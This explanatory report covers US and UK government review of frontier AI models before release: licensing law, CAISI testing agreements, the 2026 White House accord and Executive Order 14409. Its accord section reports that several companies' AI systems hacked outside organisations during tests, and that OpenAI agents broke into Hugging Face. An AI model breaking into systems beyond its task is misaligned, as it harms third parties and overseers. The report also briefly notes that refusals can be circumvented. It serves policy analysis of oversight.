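# Voluntary and binding government review of frontier AI releases

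## What approval and consultation mean in law

In a pre-release review, a government examines a frontier AI model before its developer releases it. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Governments review these models mainly because they might help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. The review takes one of two legal forms. Under formal approval, the law forbids release until an authority approves it. Under informal consultation, the developer voluntarily shares the model or its plans and remains legally free to release the model even if officials object.

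A law that applies only to frontier models needs a way to identify them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) defines frontier models as the largest yet that may also threaten national security. It measures size by training computation, with 10^26 operations as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. Computation is a crude proxy for danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, while a model's abilities often become clear only afterwards. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, instead selects models by capability, using a classified test of what they can do in cybersecurity (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

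"Release" can mean at least three things. With public access, anyone can use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), while the model stays on the company's computers. In a limited preview, only chosen customers get that access. With open weights, the developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone can download, copy and run it. A company can shut off access to a model on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded, so an authority can prevent their spread only by acting before release.

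RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, confirmed it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. It did so under pressure from the Trump administration. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that the June order gives officials 30 days before a model's release to "trusted partners" and sets no date for release to anyone else. The word "release" is easy to misread here, and press reports described the 30 days as the period before a model reaches the public.

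### From a request to a licence

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, use the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a company must demonstrate safety before the government clears its product. Under their proposal, the government could require approval for training, access through an API and publication of weights. They model this on American agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies an aircraft's design and then, separately, its production, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which issues one permit to build a reactor and another licence to run it. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives), the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies act, makes no legal distinction between these names. It defines a "license" to include a permit, certificate, approval, registration or any other form of permission.

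Several arrangements lie between a friendly phone call and a system of that kind:

1. A request. Officials ask a developer to share a model, delay it or restrict it. Refusing breaks no law.
2. A signed agreement. The developer and an agency write down what the testers may see, for how long and under what secrecy. The developer may owe the agency what it promised, but unless it promised to wait for consent, it can still release.
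3. A notification duty. A law obliges the developer to tell an authority about the model. Failing to notify is unlawful, but releasing after notification is not.
4. A power to stop a release afterwards. The developer releases without asking, and an authority that finds a danger can order changes or withdrawal.
5. A licence needed beforehand. Releasing without permission is unlawful even if the model turns out to be harmless.

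A licensing requirement is much stronger than the other arrangements because the model stays off the market if the agency does nothing, whereas under all the weaker arrangements the developer can still release it.

Belfield expected governments to move through these steps gradually. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval before training. A duty to share safety tests could similarly grow into what he calls release gate regulation, in which regulators review independent tests and decide whether to authorise deployment. If the results did not satisfy them, they would ask for more tests or stronger safeguards.

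The law firm Jones Walker makes a sharper distinction, arguing that review counts as oversight rather than observation only if the reviewer can say no. That seems right as a statement of law, but it is a less reliable guide to how companies behave. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 even though it did not think such a review process should become the long-term default. When developers treat government review as a condition of release although no law requires it, the result is de facto licensing.

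### Why a US agency needs a statute

American agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them. Section 558 of the Administrative Procedure Act, in the National Archives text, bars an agency from imposing a sanction or issuing a substantive order except within the jurisdiction Congress has delegated to it. A "sanction" includes any prohibition, requirement or limitation that affects a person's freedom, and corporations count as persons. An order to a company not to release its model therefore falls within the rule, and the agency has to name the statute that allows it.

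An executive order is an instruction from the President to the officials who work under him. The research institute LawAI stresses that it is not a law enacted by Congress, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Trump's AI EO Will Be DOA in Court* notes that such orders do not bind the public. A President can tell officials to test models, negotiate with companies or use a power that Congress has already granted, but he cannot make it an offence to release a model without a licence. The Just Security essay predicted that courts would immediately block any such attempt, and the June order itself disclaims any mandatory licensing.

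Mark and Scher looked for an existing statute that would let the government stop a release and did not find one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards body, may write standards and invite voluntary commitments, but it cannot enforce them or penalise anyone. The Defense Production Act of 1950 looks more promising, since the Biden administration relied on it for its own AI order, Executive Order 14110. It lets the President prioritise defence contracts, allocate scarce materials and compel companies to provide information. But Congress wrote it to increase the supply of things the military needs. A government might use it to make companies report large training runs, but stopping a release would require more authority than that.

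Two recent Supreme Court decisions make creative readings of existing statutes riskier. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of its powers. Mark and Scher have no doubt that licensing AI would count as a major question, and they note that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They concede that nobody challenged Executive Order 14110 in court before its repeal, so no court has ruled on how much authority the Defense Production Act gives the government over AI.

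Their conclusion that no agency can restrict frontier models at the source needs qualifying, because the executive branch can use export-control law to restrict foreign commerce under threat of civil and criminal penalties. In June 2026 the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described a "chaotic" federal ban on foreigners' use of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Export controls govern who may receive a technology. They do not give the government a general power to license releases, but they can hurt a company just as much.

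A licensing statute would bind the agency too. Under section 558, an agency must decide on a licence application within a reasonable time. Before it withdraws a licence, it must normally give the holder written notice and a chance to put things right, unless the holder wilfully broke the rules or public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. The constitutional protection of speech may add requirements such as clear standards and prompt decisions.

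### What a court can review

These limits matter only if someone can challenge the agency in court. The Administrative Procedure Act generally allows that only for "final agency action". The Supreme Court set the usual test in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). According to the treatise chapter *What Actions May Be Challenged*, the case began when irrigation districts and others challenged a wildlife agency's opinion on a federal water project. Under the test, the action must complete the agency's decision-making, so a tentative or intermediate step does not count. It must also settle rights or obligations, or have legal consequences.

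Chief Justice Roberts's (2016) opinion for the Court in *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* shows how the conditions work. Three companies wanted to mine peat on a 530-acre tract in Minnesota, and whether they needed a federal permit depended on whether the land contained protected waters. The Corps can issue either a preliminary determination, which only advises the owner that the land may contain such waters, or an approved determination, which states definitively whether it does and binds the Corps for five years.

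The companies received an approved determination that went against them, and the Court let them challenge it. The Corps's decision was final. A favourable determination would have protected the companies from government enforcement for five years, so an unfavourable one deprived them of a legal benefit. The Corps could not punish anyone for disobeying the determination itself, but the companies risked penalties of up to $37,500 a day and possible prosecution if they went ahead without a permit. Roberts saw no reason they should have to run that risk before a judge would hear them.

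An AI tester's opinion that a model may be dangerous looks a lot like the preliminary determination. It is advice that the developer can ignore without breaking any rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Defining Final Agency Action for APA and CRA Review* (2023) notes that agency recommendations usually fail the test for final agency action for this reason. In 2014, a federal appeals court refused to review a document titled "Final Guidance" because the state authorities that received it were free to disregard it.

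The legal effect of an agency letter also depends on who signs it. *D.C. Circuit Rules FTC Opinion Letter Not "Final Agency Action"* (Sheffner 2018) describes a dispute over telemarketing calls that mix recorded and live speech. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission wrote in 2016 that such calls fell under the rules on robocalls, and a trade association sued. The appeals court in Washington dismissed the case 2–1 because staff views do not bind the Commission. Judge Millett dissented, arguing that courts should look past an agency's description of its own letter to the letter's practical effects, which the industry said included imminent layoffs.

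Her view has some support elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service lists decisions in which judges treated an agency's findings as final because it was clear what the agency was about to do, or because the agency treated a supposedly non-binding interpretation as binding. So a developer that could prove that officials never accept a refusal would have an argument, though a court might reject it. If officials backed the request with a threat, the developer might also have a separate free-speech claim.

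In *Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act*, Hylas (2017) criticised the legal-effect condition because it seems to keep guidance out of court until the agency enforces something. The problem is worse for AI, because an agency with no power to forbid a release has nothing to enforce, so a court may never be able to step in. Court review can also be unavailable because the Act does not apply to the President, and a White House office counts as an agency only if it has substantial independent authority. Under the U.S. Code's *Application; definitions* (2011), Congress can also rule out court review by statute or leave a matter to an agency's discretion.

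### An invented example

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model to the public on 1 April. Government testers, who have had access for some weeks, object on 20 March. They think the model is too good at finding software flaws and want four more weeks.

Under consultation, the developer may still release the model on 1 April, wait until 29 April, or run a limited preview in the meantime. The officials can repeat their request, publish their concerns, warn the operators of vulnerable systems or look for another statute that applies, but they cannot fine the company for releasing the model. If the developer sues on 23 March, it will probably lose before any judge considers whether the testers are right, because the objection is a staff opinion, further testing might change it, and ignoring it has no legal consequence. If the developer gives in, a customer who was counting on the model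 has an even weaker case, because the company chose to wait. People who fear the model have no better case if it is released on time, because no law required the officials to decide anything.

Suppose Congress has passed a law that bars anyone from releasing a frontier model without a licence. The agency that issues licences must rule within two months of an application, and unlicensed release carries a daily fine. If a developer applies on 31 January, the ruling is due by 31 March.

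The developer's options after the objection of 20 March now depend on the form the objection takes. If the testers send a list of concerns and invite a reply, the agency has not finished, and a court would most likely find a lawsuit premature. If the head of the agency signs a refusal, the developer can sue straight away, because the decision is complete and has a clear legal effect: release on 1 April would bring fines. The judge would ask whether the statute covers the model, whether the agency applied its criteria consistently and whether its explanation fits the evidence, but she would not test the model herself. If the developer won, the court would normally order the agency to decide again, not to grant a licence, so the developer would still miss the 1 April date.

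If 31 March passes without a ruling, the developer is still barred from releasing the model. But under the Administrative Procedure Act, a failure to act counts as agency action, so the developer can ask a court to order a decision. If the agency grants a licence for vetted customers only, the developer could challenge that condition too.

A reviewable decision can be slow and expensive to obtain. Roberts cited a study in which the average applicant for an individual permit of the kind in *Hawkes* spent 788 days and $271,596 on the process. A frontier model would be long out of date by then. Mark and Scher themselves doubt that ordinary administrative procedure can keep pace with AI.

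### Six questions

Real arrangements are seldom as clean as either version of the example, and the word "voluntary" in a document does not settle what a developer can safely do. Six questions help to place them:

1. Must the developer submit the model, and under what law? In the United States, a demand with no statute behind it is legally a request.
2. By what standard does the government judge the model? A developer can neither prepare for a secret standard nor easily contest it.
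3. By what deadline must the government decide? Without one, officials can block a release simply by waiting.
4. What can the government order? It might be able to impose a delay, require changes, restrict access or force a withdrawal, or it might have no power to order anything.
5. Does the government record its reasons and publish them? A judge needs a record to review, and outsiders need to see it if they are to judge the officials.
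6. Who can challenge the result? The developer is the obvious candidate, but customers, competitors and people whom the model might harm also have something at stake.

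## Company pledges and testing agreements with government institutes

In the United States, informal consultation on frontier models grew out of voluntary commitments that companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made them in July, and eight more companies, including IBM and the chipmaker Nvidia, joined in September. According to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), the companies promised to test products internally and externally before release, guard against hackers and disloyal insiders, label AI-generated content and share information about risks.

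The government did not yet have its own institute for such testing. After President Biden's executive order on AI later that year, it set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the memoranda as a framework for giving the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on how to measure and reduce risks.

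The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security", but Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that the centre's work stayed much the same. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI also signed agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the President's AI Action Plan. A Commerce Department spokesperson described the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic as "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware, every major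 American frontier developer was now taking part, although neither of NIST's announcements mentions Meta.

### How a test runs

The developer first gives CAISI access to a model, often before its public release and frequently with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need that version because a commercial model will normally refuse requests such as help with making a nerve agent. Testing only the commercial version would show how well its refusals hold but very little about what the model could do without them. Those abilities matter because users find prompts that get around refusals, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can circumvent its safeguards, as NIST (2026) noted in an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

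CAISI is in charge of unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. (The title uses the name the centre took in autumn 2026, when Trump had federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) Under the centre's mandate, testers must concentrate on risks they can demonstrate, such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

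Some of this work needs secrecy, since judging whether a model's answer would really help someone build a weapon can require classified knowledge. The agreements therefore allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of the government may take part. These evaluators give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security AI experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies.

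CAISI then tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides what to change. The best evidence that this leads to changes comes from 2025, when CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for security flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. NIST (2025) reported that both companies had published accounts of concrete security improvements that resulted from the work. Everyone involved had an interest in making the partnership look useful, but the companies' public claims of repaired flaws are fairly specific.

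By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST's total appears to include tests done both before and after release, and NIST did not report in its announcement how many evaluations led a developer to change or postpone a model.

The methods also have gaps. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human involvement, are particularly hard to assess. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies such evaluations, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, so they could miss a serious mistake along the way. Kapoor said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

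### What the agreements require

The memoranda do not appear to be public, so outsiders have to rely on the official announcements. Based on these, the developer's main task is to provide access. The 2024 announcement uses the phrase "major new models" without defining "major", so people could disagree about whether a modest update counts. The government's side is even looser, since the institute said it planned to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on possible safety improvements.

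The announcements set no pass mark, give the testers no deadline, and mention no duty to wait for the results. NIST calls the changes that follow a test "voluntary product improvements".

A developer may release a model even after a poor test result. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the original memoranda as not legally binding, and NIST's current mandate still refers to voluntary agreements. The renegotiated agreements could contain firmer promises about access or secrecy, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observes that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies is legally required to listen to CAISI.

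A bad result could still have indirect consequences, because CAISI shares its work with officials who have powers it lacks. A developer that hands over a model without safeguards might reasonably worry about this, but the one well-documented case gives the worry little support. In June 2026 CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model only days before the Commerce Department used export controls against it. Transformer reports that the evaluations had little influence on the decision and that presidential advisers and business leaders had much more.

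### Access by consent in Britain

The British institute, AISI, also depends on developers' consent, because it has no regulatory powers and so cannot demand a model or stop a release. Transformer put its funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times, while the Associated Press later put its budget at about eight times CAISI's. The Associated Press counted only the $10 million that CAISI receives from Congress each year, whereas Transformer added half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Both ratios therefore imply an AISI budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

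The difference shows in the documents developers publish about their models' abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is suggestive evidence, but CAISI may have found flaws that it reported only in private or in classified work.

AISI also has better connections in its own government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work. AISI's findings can therefore reach people who can act on them, even though AISI cannot order a developer to do anything.

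The most advanced models AISI wants to see mostly belong to American companies, so its access depends on the US government as well as the companies' goodwill. When the US government asked for models to be withheld from AISI, the institute had no legal right to demand access.

### The state of the American institute

CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026 was $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. During those years the number of companies with agreements rose from two to five. Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the centre could use more money, partly because qualified testers can easily earn more in private companies. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thought it would eventually need about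 $100 million a year.

Tom's Hardware noted that the centre had no permanent legal standing in May 2026. In June, the House science committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill to establish it in law, with $20 million a year. Until Congress passes such a law, an administration can redirect or close the centre without asking Congress to repeal anything.

It has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days after he started. Burns had moved across the country and given up equity in Anthropic to take the job, but officials were uneasy about his ties to the company, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. An official said the department had always regarded Fall's appointment as temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as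 CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

In June 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. The halt was to last while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. White House officials also had the centre take down its announcement of the May agreements. CAISI continued testing internally. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought that the order, which relies on a classified benchmark at the National Security Agency, gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

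The halt had two exceptions, both assessments of Chinese models. NIST released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes how CAISI and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 that summer. These assessments therefore give the public little information about the unreleased American models that the agreements cover. In August members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped.

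By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that political appointees would soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the President might bring the centre more attention and money.

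An informal reporting line to a White House office makes it harder to establish who decided what, because the office can change a recommendation before any agency has signed it. Such an office is also harder to sue than the Commerce Department.

### The accord of September 2026

*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) recounts that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their systems had hacked outside organisations during tests. Public alarm grew, and on 29 September President Trump met technology executives at the White House and announced a one-page agreement, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan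 Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft therefore has no obligations under the accord, though it does have a testing agreement with CAISI.

The long extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) show what the signatories accepted. Each company is to have four layers of control:

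1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
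4. An independent committee of the board oversees the system, receives the reports and makes sure that repairs happen.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. According to the text, it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into laws or regulations.

None of the four layers gives the government access to a model or a say in its release, so a developer could comply fully without ever showing the government an unreleased model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no government-appointed auditor and specifies no single method of testing. The accord covers more of a company's internal activity than the CAISI agreements do, including training and the work of the board, but it gives officials less to examine.

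A signatory that breaks the accord faces no automatic consequences. Trump called the document "morally binding". Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* takes this to mean political and reputational pressure, because the accord creates no offence or financial penalty and gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model. A company that falsely told customers or investors that it was complying might violate existing laws against deception, but the offence would be the false statement rather than the breach of the accord.

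It is unclear who would notice a breach. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that Trump planned to name an overseer and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". In November the Associated Press found that the administration had still not said how it would monitor the companies. Musk, a signatory, described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than each company assessing only its own work. His description fits the regular meetings between companies better than it fits the external audits.

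The accord became more concrete on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies to set dates. According to the White House statement that CNA (2026) reported, the companies agreed to:

- form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026;
- announce, by the same day, a process for putting the internal controls in place;
- have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027;
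- aim to have the independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

These dates let outsiders check whether a company has, for example, hired an auditor by the end of December. Harder questions remain open, including what the auditor may see and whether anyone outside the company will read the report. The companies also set the minimum standards themselves, and they promised only to "aim" for the board meeting date.

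A company can hold back a model without a government order. On 28 September, the day before the White House meeting, OpenAI said it was postponing its Astra 6.1 model because internal tests had found that it did not meet safety standards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). But OpenAI ran the tests and made the decision itself, while Congress was under pressure to restrain the industry. A company facing stronger competition or less scrutiny could interpret similar results differently.

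### Candour and its price

One argument for voluntary testing is speed. A developer and an agency can revise a memorandum as soon as both agree, and NIST says it drafted the 2026 agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. A licensing statute would take far longer to pass, and its description of the models might be two years out of date by the time it took effect.

Developers may also be more candid with an adviser than with a regulator. They already give CAISI unreleased models, often with the safeguards removed. A company would probably hesitate more to do so if CAISI could use the results to refuse it a licence. Analysts in the Wall Street Journal report thought companies might react similarly to Executive Order 14409, changing their release plans if they feared that national-security officials would judge a model too risky.

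Voluntary testing works best when the testers are competent, and CAISI has a good technical reputation. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led model alignment work at OpenAI. In June 2026, OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre and called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. That endorsement is hard to interpret because OpenAI has worked with the testers and is well placed to judge their skill, but a company also has reason to prefer a tester with no power to reject its models.

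The privacy that encourages candour also makes the results hard for anyone else to use. Taylor, who established the US centre, argues that AI capabilities are growing much faster than the capacity to check them, and that powerful systems need consistent testing against public benchmarks that people can interpret. Public tests would let outsiders compare models and question a lenient verdict. Confidential testing would still be necessary, because developers can prepare for a test they have seen, and nobody should publish a detailed test of weapons knowledge. But CAISI's reports on Chinese models suggest that a government could publish its general methods and main conclusions while keeping the dangerous details secret.

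The accord also raises doubt about the purpose of government testers. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights and technology organisation, asked the Associated Press what role they have if the largest companies are also setting up their own evaluation systems and hiring outside evaluators. One answer is that officials can draw on classified knowledge and do not depend on developers' fees. Private evaluators are in a weaker position because companies can limit their access or stop using them. But a developer can also stop cooperating with CAISI, because no law requires it to continue.

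The successes NIST has published are repairs, which usually cost a developer little and improve its product. Keeping a finished model off the market for several months would cost much more, and if CAISI advised a developer to do that, it could rely only on the developer's goodwill and the possibility that a more powerful part of the government would step in.

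## Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 brought more powerful agencies into the review of frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects secret government networks, decides which models the review covers. The NSA, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency had to design the procedure. The order is public, but the White House has refused to publish the framework that sets out how the review works.

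### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to prepare a review with four steps:

1. Officials measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark. They also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but a developer has no right to see them.
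2. A developer asks the government whether a model still under development is over the threshold. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the homeland cybersecurity agency.
3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property are to protect the model during that time.
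4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, the organisations that get the model early. The stated aims are secure innovation and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order, although CAISI tests for both dangers.

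Every step depends on the developer's consent. A company that never approaches the government breaks no rule, and designation does not require it to hand over the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers do not participate, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

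Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. The order therefore gives officials no power to stop a release. A clause near the end denies everyone any right enforceable against the government, so a company cannot use the order to challenge officials who ignore the procedure.

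### What happens after 30 days

The 30-day period ends when a model is released to trusted partners, although press reports often give the impression that public release directly follows the government's access. CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*, for example, describes a programme for sharing powerful models with the government "before they are released to the public".

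If a developer gives the government a covered model on 1 September and officials take the full 30 days, trusted partners get it on 1 October under the order's text. The public might wait another two weeks or another six months, and the legal scholar Heath notes in Just Security that the developer and the government could decide never to release it more widely. The common account, in which the public can use the model on 1 October, is right only if the developer skips the partner stage and releases it to everyone at once.

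The order also doesn't specify what the 30 days are for. Heath found only a suggestion in press coverage that officials would use them to find and address vulnerabilities. That could mean repairing the model so that it refuses to help attackers, or using it to find flaws in other people's software and patch them before criminals get access to the model. Agencies may also want the model for their own work. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on making the most advanced models widely available to national-security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

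The purpose of the review determines what counts as a bad result. A high score on a hacking test is a reason to demand better safeguards if officials are checking the model's safety, but a reason to let hospitals and banks use the model sooner if officials want to give defenders a head start. The order attaches no consequence to the result in either case. It has no pass mark and no procedure for extending the 30 days, and it does not require officials to report what they found.

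The length of the access period was a compromise. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted only 14. Trump postponed signing one version in May because he was concerned it would get "in the way" of America's lead over China. The final version also added the Commerce Secretary, whose department houses CAISI, to the officials whom the designers had to consult, but it did not give the department control.

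Heath thinks the largest developers have good reasons to cooperate anyway, because they help decide who gets the best models first and the government's involvement makes them look responsible, while smaller rivals struggle to catch up. The lobbying against the 90-day review is some evidence against this, since companies that wanted to use the review to control the market would have had less reason to shorten it. But a company can dislike delay and still value a say in who else gets access.

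### The 2023 order compared

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, had almost the opposite design. It used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, report on their training runs, their protection of the models' weights, and the results of their safety tests. The order required only notification, so a company could report an alarming test result and release the model the next day without approval.

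The duty ended on 20 January 2025, when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but had not yet made it final.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the 2026 order a sturdier foundation for reviewing models because a government benchmark can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. However, developers could check the 2023 threshold themselves, while they have to ask the NSA about the new one.

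The text of Executive Order 14409 was less coercive than that of the 2023 order, but government actions outside the text put pressure behind it. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, and two weeks after that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the export controls were an implicit threat to every later model, which made the framework "voluntary" in name only. It accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that one president can now do this without published rules or review by a court.

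### The framework stays private

On 3 August 2026, a White House official announced that the framework "was complete by the deadline" but would not reveal its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, White House staff went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Officials told the companies that the White House would not publish it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) adds that officials planned a public event later that month to promote the framework.

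A few details of the framework have leaked. The government would store models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who uses them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). These storage rules address a real concern, since unreleased models held by the government would be an attractive target for foreign spies. Several administration officials would take part in the review, with no single office in charge. This is less reassuring, because a developer that dislikes a decision may not be able to find out who made it.

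The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes it as a review of certain models whose developers do not release their code. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was considering expanding it to open models. The omission is odd for a security review, since nobody can recall an open model after release.

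White House staff shared a draft of the framework with companies, which sent back edits, but by September even those companies were "essentially relying on memory" for its contents, sources told Axios. The sources also said that the framework has no process for companies to report publicly on harm that an advanced model causes before its release. OpenAI's agents caused such harm in July, when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

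People on both the left and right objected to the secrecy. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which generally favours light regulation, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". Sam Hammond of the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation filed his own request for a copy. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

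None of this made the framework's text public. *The Many Open Questions*, an October Lawfare article by Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, still listed basic points that outsiders did not know. These included which models the framework covers, who has access to the text, and whether developers may share covered models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to the British AISI.

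### The case for secrecy and its limits

The administration says it is keeping the framework private for national security and because the document is still changing. The security argument is easy to accept for some of the material. If officials published the benchmark, developers could train models to score below the threshold, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. Publishing a list of trusted partners would also show hackers which organisations have tools that nobody else has yet.

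The case for secrecy is much weaker for the procedure. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) compares the framework with export controls on encryption and computing hardware. For decades, the government published the key lengths and performance figures that triggered those controls but kept its methods of assessment classified. De Mooy, a policy consultant who considers review before release reasonable in principle, proposes similar public criteria for AI, based on computing power or capabilities.

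The comparison is imperfect because an engineer can read off the length of an encryption key, while a model's hacking ability has to be tested. With a rough public screen, developers would still know when they should contact the government. The difficulty of measuring hacking ability also doesn't justify withholding how long a review can take, who signs the decision or how an organisation applies to become a trusted partner.

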